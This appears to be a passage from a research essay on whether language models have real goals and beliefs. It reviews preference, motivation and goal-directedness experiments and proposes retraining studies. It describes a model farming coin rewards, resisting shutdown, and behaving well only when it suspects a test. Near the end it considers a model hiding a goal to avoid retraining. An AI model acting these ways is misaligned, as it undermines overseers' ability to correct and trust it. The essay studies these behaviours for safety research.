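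Getting a goal from somebody else doesn't disqualify it. A nurse who gives a patient his tablets at six because that is the time on the chart may very much want to do it on time. But she has her own reasons for following the chart, such as concern for the patient or for her job. The sceptic's case is strongest if a model has no such underlying reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein consider one candidate, a stable underlying goal of pleasing the user, which would make a model behave differently with different users. They suggest that its inconsistent statements might then be lies rather than signs that it lacks beliefs. But almost any reply could please somebody, so researchers would have to specify in advance which replies would count against this proposal.

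Another view attributes the wants to the persona. This view is compatible with a model behaving differently from one session to the next, because each session counts as a separate agent. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model writes poetry one day and plays chess the next. The chess player has no interest in poetry but wants to win, and this desire explains its moves better than anything about the model as a whole. A persona's wants could be intricate and still end with the session, as Macbeth's end with the performance. But developers train models to play the same Assistant character in every conversation, so some of its wants, such as being helpful, might last much longer than a single session.

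Others could say that models have real but shallow wants, as people often do. A man may sincerely want a neighbouring village to win a flower show but be unwilling to cross the road to vote for it. Patrick Butlin's account of agency and desire allows for something similar in language agents. His condition for agency is learning to pursue a goal over several steps, which agents trained by rewarding success on long tasks plausibly meet. For desire, he requires that an agent reason from its goals, as a coding agent seems to do when it writes "the test fails, so I'll fix the date format". He also requires a coherent, learned set of goals, which is harder to meet because the coding agent got its goal from the prompt a few minutes earlier.

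Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires are the best explanation of it, whatever is going on inside. Coding agents give us good reason to apply this view to models. They divide a large job into smaller ones, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when it fails. An engineer who assumes that the agent wants the tests to pass can predict its next move much better than one who thinks only about the probabilities of words. Goldstein and Levinstein find this evidence striking but not decisive. They also cite games in which a model's earlier role affected its later choices. After deciding whether to accept another player's split of some money, one version of ChatGPT tended to offer more when it proposed a split itself. They take this as a sign of strategy, but it could also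 be the sensitivity to context that makes sceptics doubt that models have lasting wants.

If attributing desires to a model is justified because it helps predict the model's behaviour, then an attribution fails when the prediction is wrong. For example, anyone who says that a model wants pandas to survive is predicting that it will do something to help pandas when it can.

### Working for a preferred outcome

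*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested a prediction of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes saved a given number of people of one religion or nationality, some saved animals, and others were political policies. They fitted utilities to these choices by the same method as *Utility Engineering*. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889. All seven models ranked saving 60 humans first in the list that included animals, and they almost always ranked saving more members of any one group above saving fewer.

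Next, the models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing what was at stake.

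If the preferences were incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. The panel called ties in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and these entries won 51.2% of the remaining 3,865 (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect on these tasks, but not a very small one.

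A result like this would mean little if the models could not have written better or the judges could not have noticed the difference. To check for this, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt and ran the same kind of comparison. The table shows how often the entry written under the first condition won, counting only comparisons that had a winner.

| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
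|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try harder against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Their reports on technical failures were about 66 words longer on average, and their translations were more fluent. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so length accounted for some of the quality they saw. Length doesn't explain the result for preferences, because the models wrote hardly any more for outcomes they preferred.

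It is less clear that the instruction motivated the model. It may only have told the model what was wanted, as an order for a finer suit tells a tailor what to make. Calling a model "world-class" gives it even less reason to work hard and no new skill, yet it still helped. This fits the persona view rather well, since a model playing a world-class essayist should write as one would.

One exception is that models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of the time. This looks like an aversion that reduces effort, but the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the poorer work may have been a partial refusal.

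### Objections to the experiment

The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed. Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same sort of prompt and did change the models' work. He adds that when the models wrote out their reasoning, they took the competition at face value much more often than they expressed suspicion. The second point is more convincing. A model trained to avoid helping with harm may hold back even when it thinks a request is fiction, so its reluctance doesn't show that it believed the rest of the prompt.

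Training also pushes models to write well, so they may already have been doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by comparing entries for preferred outcomes with entries from the ordinary prompt in the effort experiment, which offered funding for a children's hospital. The preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time. The instruction to try harder easily beat that same prompt, so the models could have written better entries for preferred outcomes but didn't. We can learn little about incentives from standard tests of mathematics and coding. On one coding test, models solved 57.7% of problems for preferred outcomes and 59.5% for dispreferred ones, but Ackerman says that urging models to try harder made no difference on such tests either.

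Post-training might have broken a link between preference and effort that exists in base models, which learned from human writers, who often work harder for causes they care about. The study did not test a base model. Ackerman agrees that doing so would be interesting, but he sees no reason to expect base models to act on their preferences more. The study also had no human comparison. A professional translator may take equal care whether her fee goes to her favourite charity or to one she finds dull, and that would not show that she has no favourite.

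The preferences might also have been too weak to matter. If so, pairs with a bigger difference in utility should have shown a bigger effect, but they didn't reliably do so across the whole range. The tenth of pairs with the largest difference did produce the highest rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes this to models writing badly for policies they strongly disliked, and says they did not write better for policies they liked. If he is right, strong dislikes may affect effort in a way that likes do not, and harmful outcomes fit that pattern.

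Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing essays, and found no effect there. They conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model as an animal's desires would. They did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and they accept that such motives could appear in other settings or later models. On the working definition, the seven models did well on consistent trade-offs and badly on effort. We would expect this result if the models had shallow wants, or if they could rank two outcomes without wanting either.

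### Reports of motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* reaches a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers asked five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The ratings varied a good deal between tasks, and were high for explaining computer code and low for counting from 1 to 1 billion. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average.

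The ratings also predicted behaviour. When the researchers offered a model two tasks in a fresh session and it consistently picked the same one, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41) and more apparent effort (0.31 to 0.44). Another model scored both.

Ackerman points out that these comparisons are between different tasks, whereas his experiment kept the task the same and changed only what success would bring. A model that reports how much it would like to do a task may be predicting how well it will do it. The study gives some support for this, because when models rated separate aspects of their motivation, their sense of mastery and lack of fear were closely related to their overall rating, although interest, challenge and value mattered more. Some low-rated tasks, such as counting to a billion, were also impossible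 to finish, so a model that stopped early may have stopped for that reason rather than from lack of interest.

The experiment also doesn't show that choosing a task makes a model work harder on it. The researchers told each model to pick a task and carry it out, but stopped it as soon as it had picked. They measured work in separate sessions where the model had no choice of task.

In other parts of the study, the researchers did hold the task constant. They put a sentence or two before it, such as a promise of $1,000 for success, and compared the results with those from the task alone. Promises of money and threats of punishment made models more likely to pick a task, but their effects on the work itself varied from model to model. Much as Zhou and Ackerman found, incentives changed choices more reliably than they changed effort. A threatened loss of money had more effect and consistently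 made answers longer.

Telling models that a task was futile or meaningless reduced effort and quality in every model. However, one of these prompts included the statement that "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could easily take as permission to do less. Models may therefore have reduced their effort for the same reason they responded to the instruction to try harder, which is that they roughly follow the prompt.

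It is also unclear whose motivation the models were reporting. The researchers asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what participants expected of a person and 0.39 with what they expected of an AI. Models claimed to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, as a persona drawn from human writing probably would. Participants expected this motivation of humans but not of AI.

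*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fall between those of the two studies. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice and refusals are both choices between options, so a preference that appears in a forced choice can affect them fairly directly, whereas to improve an essay it would have to influence hundreds of smaller decisions about wording.

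### Choices with a price

Researchers can observe more when a model can move around and choose how to spend its time than when it answers a single question. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes a virtual corridor with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. The letters in one room covered subjects the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, these often involved consciousness. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive chores and harsh criticism of the model. After a tour, each model could visit rooms and read letters freely.

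In some sessions, the researchers announced after four letters that entering a room now cost coins. The favourite room cost 20, the critical one cost 2, and the model had 200 to spend. In other sessions, the model instead earned coins for entering a room, 20 for the critical room and 2 for the favourite. The table shows the average share of letters each model read in its favourite room over ten sessions. A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters there.

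| Model | Free choice | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 spent their time roughly as their earlier statements predicted, which is better evidence of a want than another statement would be. Opus 4's preference also held up best when acting on it cost coins. But in the sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it never had to give up anything to visit its favourite room. The first four letters also came before any mention of coins, and models often read only about a dozen in a session, which makes the preference look more robust than it was.

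Rewards influenced the models more strongly, even though nobody had told them what the coins were for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly entered and left the critical room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session. A rule in the prompt was enough to give it an aim, which it pursued more vigorously than anything it had said it liked. This is effort without persistence, since the aim appeared with the rule and depended on it.

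Tagliabue and Dung also tested persistence with a questionnaire. They gave the three Claude models and a version of Llama 42 statements that psychologists use to measure wellbeing, on matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 177.7 under the ordinary prompt and 204.0 when it had to put its answer in a block of computer code. Sonnet 4's score rose from 170.3 to 198.0 when the prompt asked it to assume that it disliked cats. Neither change to the prompt has much to do with wellbeing. Within each version of the prompt, however, the answers agreed with one another, even though the model saw each statement in a separate session. Each prompt seems to have brought out a fairly coherent character, but not always the same one. This fits the persona view better than the idea that a model has a single set of lasting wants.

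The sessions with rewards also produced the closest case to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In one of them, Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist the temptation to revisit rooms to collect coins. It stopped in the corridor, criticised its own behaviour as hypocritical, and read almost nothing more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, described its coin collecting as a successful strategy. Opus 4 may have written what a thoughtful character would write in that position, but it also gave up the coins. In another session, though, it spent most of its time going in and out of the critical room and gave a noble reason for doing so.

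## How claims about an AI system's goals and beliefs can be tested

Claude Opus 4 may have gone in and out of the critical room for the noble reason it gave, or it may have done so to get the coins and made up an excuse. Its behaviour fits both explanations. The same problem arises with much simpler choices, and it applies to beliefs as well as goals.

Suppose the paperclip agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains tomorrow and winning a dollar if it stays dry. The natural conclusion is that it thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. But it might think rain is only 25% likely and value money three times as much when it rains, because wet weather makes deliveries expensive. The two bets would then be worth the same to it, since

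0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

### Trading beliefs against values

Under what economists call state-dependent utility, the value of a dollar depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) illustrates this with a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If her death would halve the value of money to him, he will prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks the odds are even. If her death would make money worthless to him, he will pay nothing for a bet on it, and the theorist will wrongly infer that he thinks she can't die.

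The exchange works for any agent that maximises expected utility. If it gives state s a probability P(s) and outcome x in that state a utility u(x, s), we can pick any positive number a(s) for each state and write

P′(s) = P(s)a(s) / Σ P(t)a(t) and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s),

where the sum runs over all the states. The new beliefs and values lead to exactly the same choices. With a = 3 for rain and a = 1 for dry weather, the agent that thought rain 25% likely becomes one that thinks it 50% likely and values money equally in both.

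Watching how the agent responds to news doesn't distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose it hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. On the first interpretation, its odds on rain go from 1:1 to 2:1. On the second, they go from 1:3 to 2:3, and a dollar is still worth three times as much to it in the rain. On both, the agent now values the bet on rain twice as much as the bet on a dry day.

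Standard theorems derive a unique probability from an agent's choices, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that this probability is unique only once someone has decided which outcomes count as constant across states. One remedy is to treat "a dollar in the rain" and "a dollar in dry weather" as different outcomes, but Baccelli objects that the theorems then require preferences about impossible options, such as receiving "a dollar in the rain" on a dry day.

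Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory avoids impossible options by having the agent rank propositions about the world. Bolker (1998) explained its main condition in *The Logic of Decision*: if A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. But Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory* that the ranking does not determine a single set of probabilities.

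For example, the agent might think it has a 50% chance of filling an order, and value success at 1 and failure at −1. If we replace every probability P with P(1 + V/2) and every value V with V/(1 + V/2), the agent is 75% confident of success, and values success at about 0.67 and failure at −2. Higher values stay higher, so the agent ranks every proposition as it did before, and we could describe it either as realistic and even-tempered or as confident and terrified of failing.

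Some of these alternative descriptions are strange. In Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex*, a traveller chooses between two paths in one of two equally likely worlds. After a similar exchange, the traveller makes the same choice, but taking the left path is now evidence about which world it is in. We could reasonably reject that description because a choice of path shouldn't reveal what lies at the end of it, but this assumption about sensible beliefs doesn't come from the traveller's choices.

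*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* notes that the same ambiguity arises when behaviour changes. If the paperclip agent starts ordering from two suppliers after retraining, it may trust suppliers less, or it may be more worried about running out.

The goals and beliefs of an agent that violates expected utility may be easier to identify. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that, under some more general theories of choice under uncertainty, an observer can often identify both utilities and beliefs. The observer would still need to know which theory describes the agent.

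### When the agent might plan badly

So far we have assumed that the agent does what it believes will best achieve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

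"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function fits an agent's behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner, meaning a rule for turning rewards into actions. Suppose an agent always orders wire on Mondays. It could be rewarded for doing so and choose perfectly, be penalised for doing so and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from a fixed habit. The result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

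Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that standard, the three odd explanations are among the simplest, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that loves paperclips from one that hates them but always acts against its own goals. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex than the odd explanations, and they support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

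People nevertheless agree fairly often about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they do not learn these assumptions from observation alone. We could apply the same assumptions to a language model, but its mistakes may not resemble ours, so we should expect to misjudge it more often than we misjudge people.

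### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Baccelli thinks that any complete solution to state-dependent utility must use preferences beyond those shown in actual choices. He favours asking agents about hypothetical cases in which the probabilities are fixed. If we tell the agent the chance of rain is 50%, the version that values money equally in all weather will still be indifferent between the two bets, while the version that values it three times as much in the rain will prefer the bet on rain. Once we know how much the agent values money in each state, we can infer its beliefs from its ordinary bets.

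People can't adopt a new belief on request, so it isn't clear what such answers mean when people give them. The method suits language models better because researchers can write the probability into the prompt and give each version of the prompt to a fresh copy of the model, although they would have to check that the model accepted the number.

An agent's history is also evidence about its beliefs. If it has read weather records in which one day in four was wet, a 25% chance of rain is a more plausible belief than a 50% chance, assuming it learns reasonably well. Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the agent's network, which they can examine far more thoroughly than a human brain.

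### Reading a map from a model's activity

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a text grid with walls and a marked goal, and asked it to reach the goal one square at a time. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so hidden walls or forgotten locations could not explain its mistakes.

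The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 78.7% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was no door and the key was useless, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. An observer of only those moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with goals because collecting them is common in games.

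To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe, here a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe was right about 70% of the time and tended to place the agent and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probe predicted. Between 42% and 74% of them would have been, depending on the size of the grid. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in mazes.

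If the map shows what the model believed, many of its apparent failures to pursue its goal came from mistaken beliefs. For example, an agent that turns left because it wrongly thinks the goal is on the left is still pursuing the goal.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The model has only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so a random move would be right on a mistaken map perhaps a quarter to half of the time. The figures for mazes are therefore unimpressive, but those for open grids are hard to explain by chance. The probe may also have introduced some of the errors in the map. At every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the model probably encoded information that the probe missed.

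Arghal and colleagues did not test whether the map causes the moves. They could do this by altering the model's internal activity so that the decoded goal moves to another square, leaving the text unchanged, and seeing where the agent goes. Such a test seems feasible, because earlier work they cite found that a model trained to predict Othello moves had an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions.

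Another test used a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first four moves right 13% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. After the model reasoned, that figure fell to 9%, but accuracy on the next move alone rose from 40% to 54%. The model therefore seems to hold a rough plan. This is only weak evidence that the agent is a maximiser in the calculation sense, because the probe did not show the model scoring one plan against another.

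### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure directly how far an agent is pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing the goal in question. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores zero. Everitt and colleagues first estimate what the agent is able to do, then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. If the paperclip agent can make at most 80 boxes a day and makes 80, its failure to make 100 doesn't count against it.

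Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, moving away from it may be a bluff, and working out the best strategy soon takes too much computation. Researchers who look inside the agent must still decide how finely to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

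The score does depend on the goal and setting the researcher has in mind, but once the researcher has specified both, the prediction can still be wrong. A researcher can also distinguish two descriptions of a goal by finding a case where they predict different behaviour, for instance by replacing the cheese with some other food. Nobody can test every pair of descriptions, so anyone who makes a claim about an agent's goal should say which alternatives the tests have ruled out.

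### Why probes need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't determine what a model believes or wants by looking inside it unless they also observe what it does in many different settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Both states can guide what she says, and both have to fit with her other claims, so a probe trained to detect what a model treats as true could pick up either. Philosophers distinguish them by varying the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake.

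Suppose the paperclip agent plans its week as though the wire will arrive on Thursday. If circumstances change so that a late delivery would ruin a customer, the agent may order some wire from elsewhere. An agent that was 95% sure of the date would also have more reason to take precautions, so the order alone doesn't show that the agent had merely accepted the date. The researchers would also need to check whether its estimate of the chance of a late delivery had changed.

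Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They compare relying on probes to trying to understand flight by studying a single feather. However, the rain example shows that behaviour also has limits as evidence, no matter how much of it is observed. Probes and behaviour are more useful together, because a probe can suggest what an agent believes, and testing the agent in a new situation can show whether that belief explains its behaviour.

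A 2026 proposal for a science of model motivations distinguishes a model's behaviour from its intentions in a particular episode, and both from the lasting structure of drives, values and priorities behind them. Two models may behave identically on almost every ordinary request and differ only in rare cases, so the proposal calls for combining evidence from inside the network with experiments in which rival accounts of a model's motives predict different behaviour.

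One proposed method reconstructs a model's "constitution", a ranked set of priorities, from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity. If avoiding harm outranks being helpful, for example, the reconstruction should predict when the model stops helping. So far this is a research programme with few results, and its proponents warn that a model's real priorities may be too complex to describe in English.

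Researchers can check such methods on models whose goals they already know. One team could train a model to favour staples whenever it has a choice, then see whether a second team can discover this without help. The second team should also receive a model with no such training, because a method that finds secret goals in every model is useless. A method that passes this test might still fail on other models, because a deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

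### An experiment that changes only the goal

None of the fine-tuning experiments changed only a model's goal. To test whether goals can be separated from beliefs, an experiment must give two copies of a model the same text and vary only what their training rewards.

The researchers could start with a model that they have already trained to make paperclips. They would write several thousand pairs of work records, with both records in a pair describing the same day in the same style. One would end with more paperclips and the other with more staples. Training would then reward the model for preferring one record to the other. The researchers would divide copies of the model into four groups:

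- The switched group learns to prefer the record with more staples.
- The continued group learns to prefer the record with more paperclips.
- The sham group gets the same records and the same amount of training, but a coin toss decides which record in each pair earns the reward.
- The prompted group gets no further training, only a system prompt telling it to make staples.

The sham group shows how much retraining alone changes the model. Random rewards might weaken its old goal, so the continued group provides a second comparison.

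The researchers would first have to confirm that the goal had changed. They could put the switched agents in an unfamiliar factory with no instructions about products and see which product they make. They could then tell the agents that the company wants paperclips after all. If the agents immediately go back to making paperclips, their final goal may have been to please the company all along, with the training changing only their belief about what would please it.

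Every copy would take four kinds of test before and after training. Factual questions would cover wire, suppliers and general knowledge, with and without the option to say "I don't know". To measure coverage, the researchers would let the agents work for several simulated weeks with a library of documents and see which subjects they learned about. Questions about whether strangers and suppliers are trustworthy would measure general outlook. Finally, the agents would describe themselves and predict their own choices. A switched agent should say that it prefers staples, so the researchers would score these answers on whether they match its behaviour, not on whether they stay the same.

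An agent that makes staples may care more about the staple-wire supplier, so its bets on deliveries could change even if its beliefs did not. Asking it to choose between the same bets with the probabilities stated in the prompt would show how much of the change came from caring more.

The effect of the new goal is the change in the switched group minus the change in the sham group. If average trust in suppliers fell from 3.6 to 3.0 in the switched group and from 3.6 to 3.1 in the sham group, only 0.1 of the fall would be due to the goal. If the change varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the researchers would need about 63 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only three or four runs in each group to detect an effect of 0.5.

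If goals and beliefs are as separate as in the fruit program, only the agents' views of themselves should change. The orchard example also predicts a difference in coverage, but only after the agents have had time to choose what to read. The persona selection model predicts that switching to staples will change the agents' outlook little, and that learning to send customers underfilled boxes will change it more. The researchers could test this by adding a group that learns to underfill boxes. If outlook changed in that group but not in the switched group, the cause would probably be the character that the goal implies rather than the change of goal itself.

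### Telling four kinds of agent apart

A similar approach can help explain resistance to shutdown. Suppose an operator announces a shutdown while an order is unfinished. The table shows how four simple kinds of agent are predicted to respond when researchers change one thing at a time. The maximiser values only paperclips and is a maximiser in the calculation sense, and the reflex is a trained habit of finishing tasks.

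| Kind of agent | More paperclips depend on its staying on | Same facts, different framing | "I" comes to mean something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | Resists more, unless a replacement would make as many | No change, if it believes the facts are the same | No change, if output is unaffected |
| Persona | Resists if the character would | Changes if the new wording suggests another character or story | Protects whatever the character now calls "I" |
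| Trained reflex | No change while the task remains unfinished | Changes if the usual cues disappear | No change |
| Instruction-follower | No change, unless the instructions mention output | Changes only if the wording alters what it has been told to do | No change, unless the instructions refer to it |

A maximiser that valued its own survival would behave differently in the last column, because changing its idea of itself would change what it tried to protect. The models that learned new self-conceptions resisted in roughly that pattern, but the pattern also fits a persona. To distinguish the two, researchers could keep the model's self-conception fixed and describe the same shutdown as a game, a news report and a maintenance notice. A persona's resistance might vary a great deal between these descriptions, but a maximiser's should not, as long as it believed the consequences were the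 same.

An instruction-follower ordered to make as many paperclips as possible will look just like a paperclip maximiser. Researchers could tell them apart by cancelling the order, since only the instruction-follower would stop. A real model may also be a mixture, following instructions in most situations and falling back on a habit when the instructions conflict, so researchers should expect different descriptions to predict its behaviour best in different conditions.

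### When a model suspects a test

These predictions assume that the agent believes the situation is real. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal. A maximiser that expected its developers to retrain it for resisting might therefore allow every shutdown it thought was a test and resist one it thought was real. A persona might behave as a well-mannered AI would when tested, and an instruction-follower might do what it thought the testers wanted. Only the reflex should be the same whether or not the agent believes the situation is real, if the test contains the usual cues.

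Suspicion can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 40% of the cases it believes are real and 5% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of the researchers' scenarios as tests, they will observe resistance in

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

of runs, less than a third of the rate in cases it believes are real.

Sorting runs by whether the model mentions a test, as in the blackmail experiment, also misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Friedman and Duede warn that models' reports about their own workings are often misleading. Researchers would do better to vary suspicion at random, by telling some copies of the model that they are in an evaluation and giving others the same task with more realistic details. They could also use a probe to look for signs of suspicion inside the network, after checking the probe on cases where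 they had controlled what the model was told.

The experiment with paperclips and staples is less vulnerable to this problem, because suspicion that affects every group equally cancels out when the researchers compare the groups. It would not cancel out if the training made the switched agents more suspicious. Those agents would have little reason to lie about the properties of wire, but an agent that wanted to keep making staples might hide that goal from anyone who could retrain it. The researchers should therefore compare what the agents say about themselves with what they make when nobody appears to be checking.
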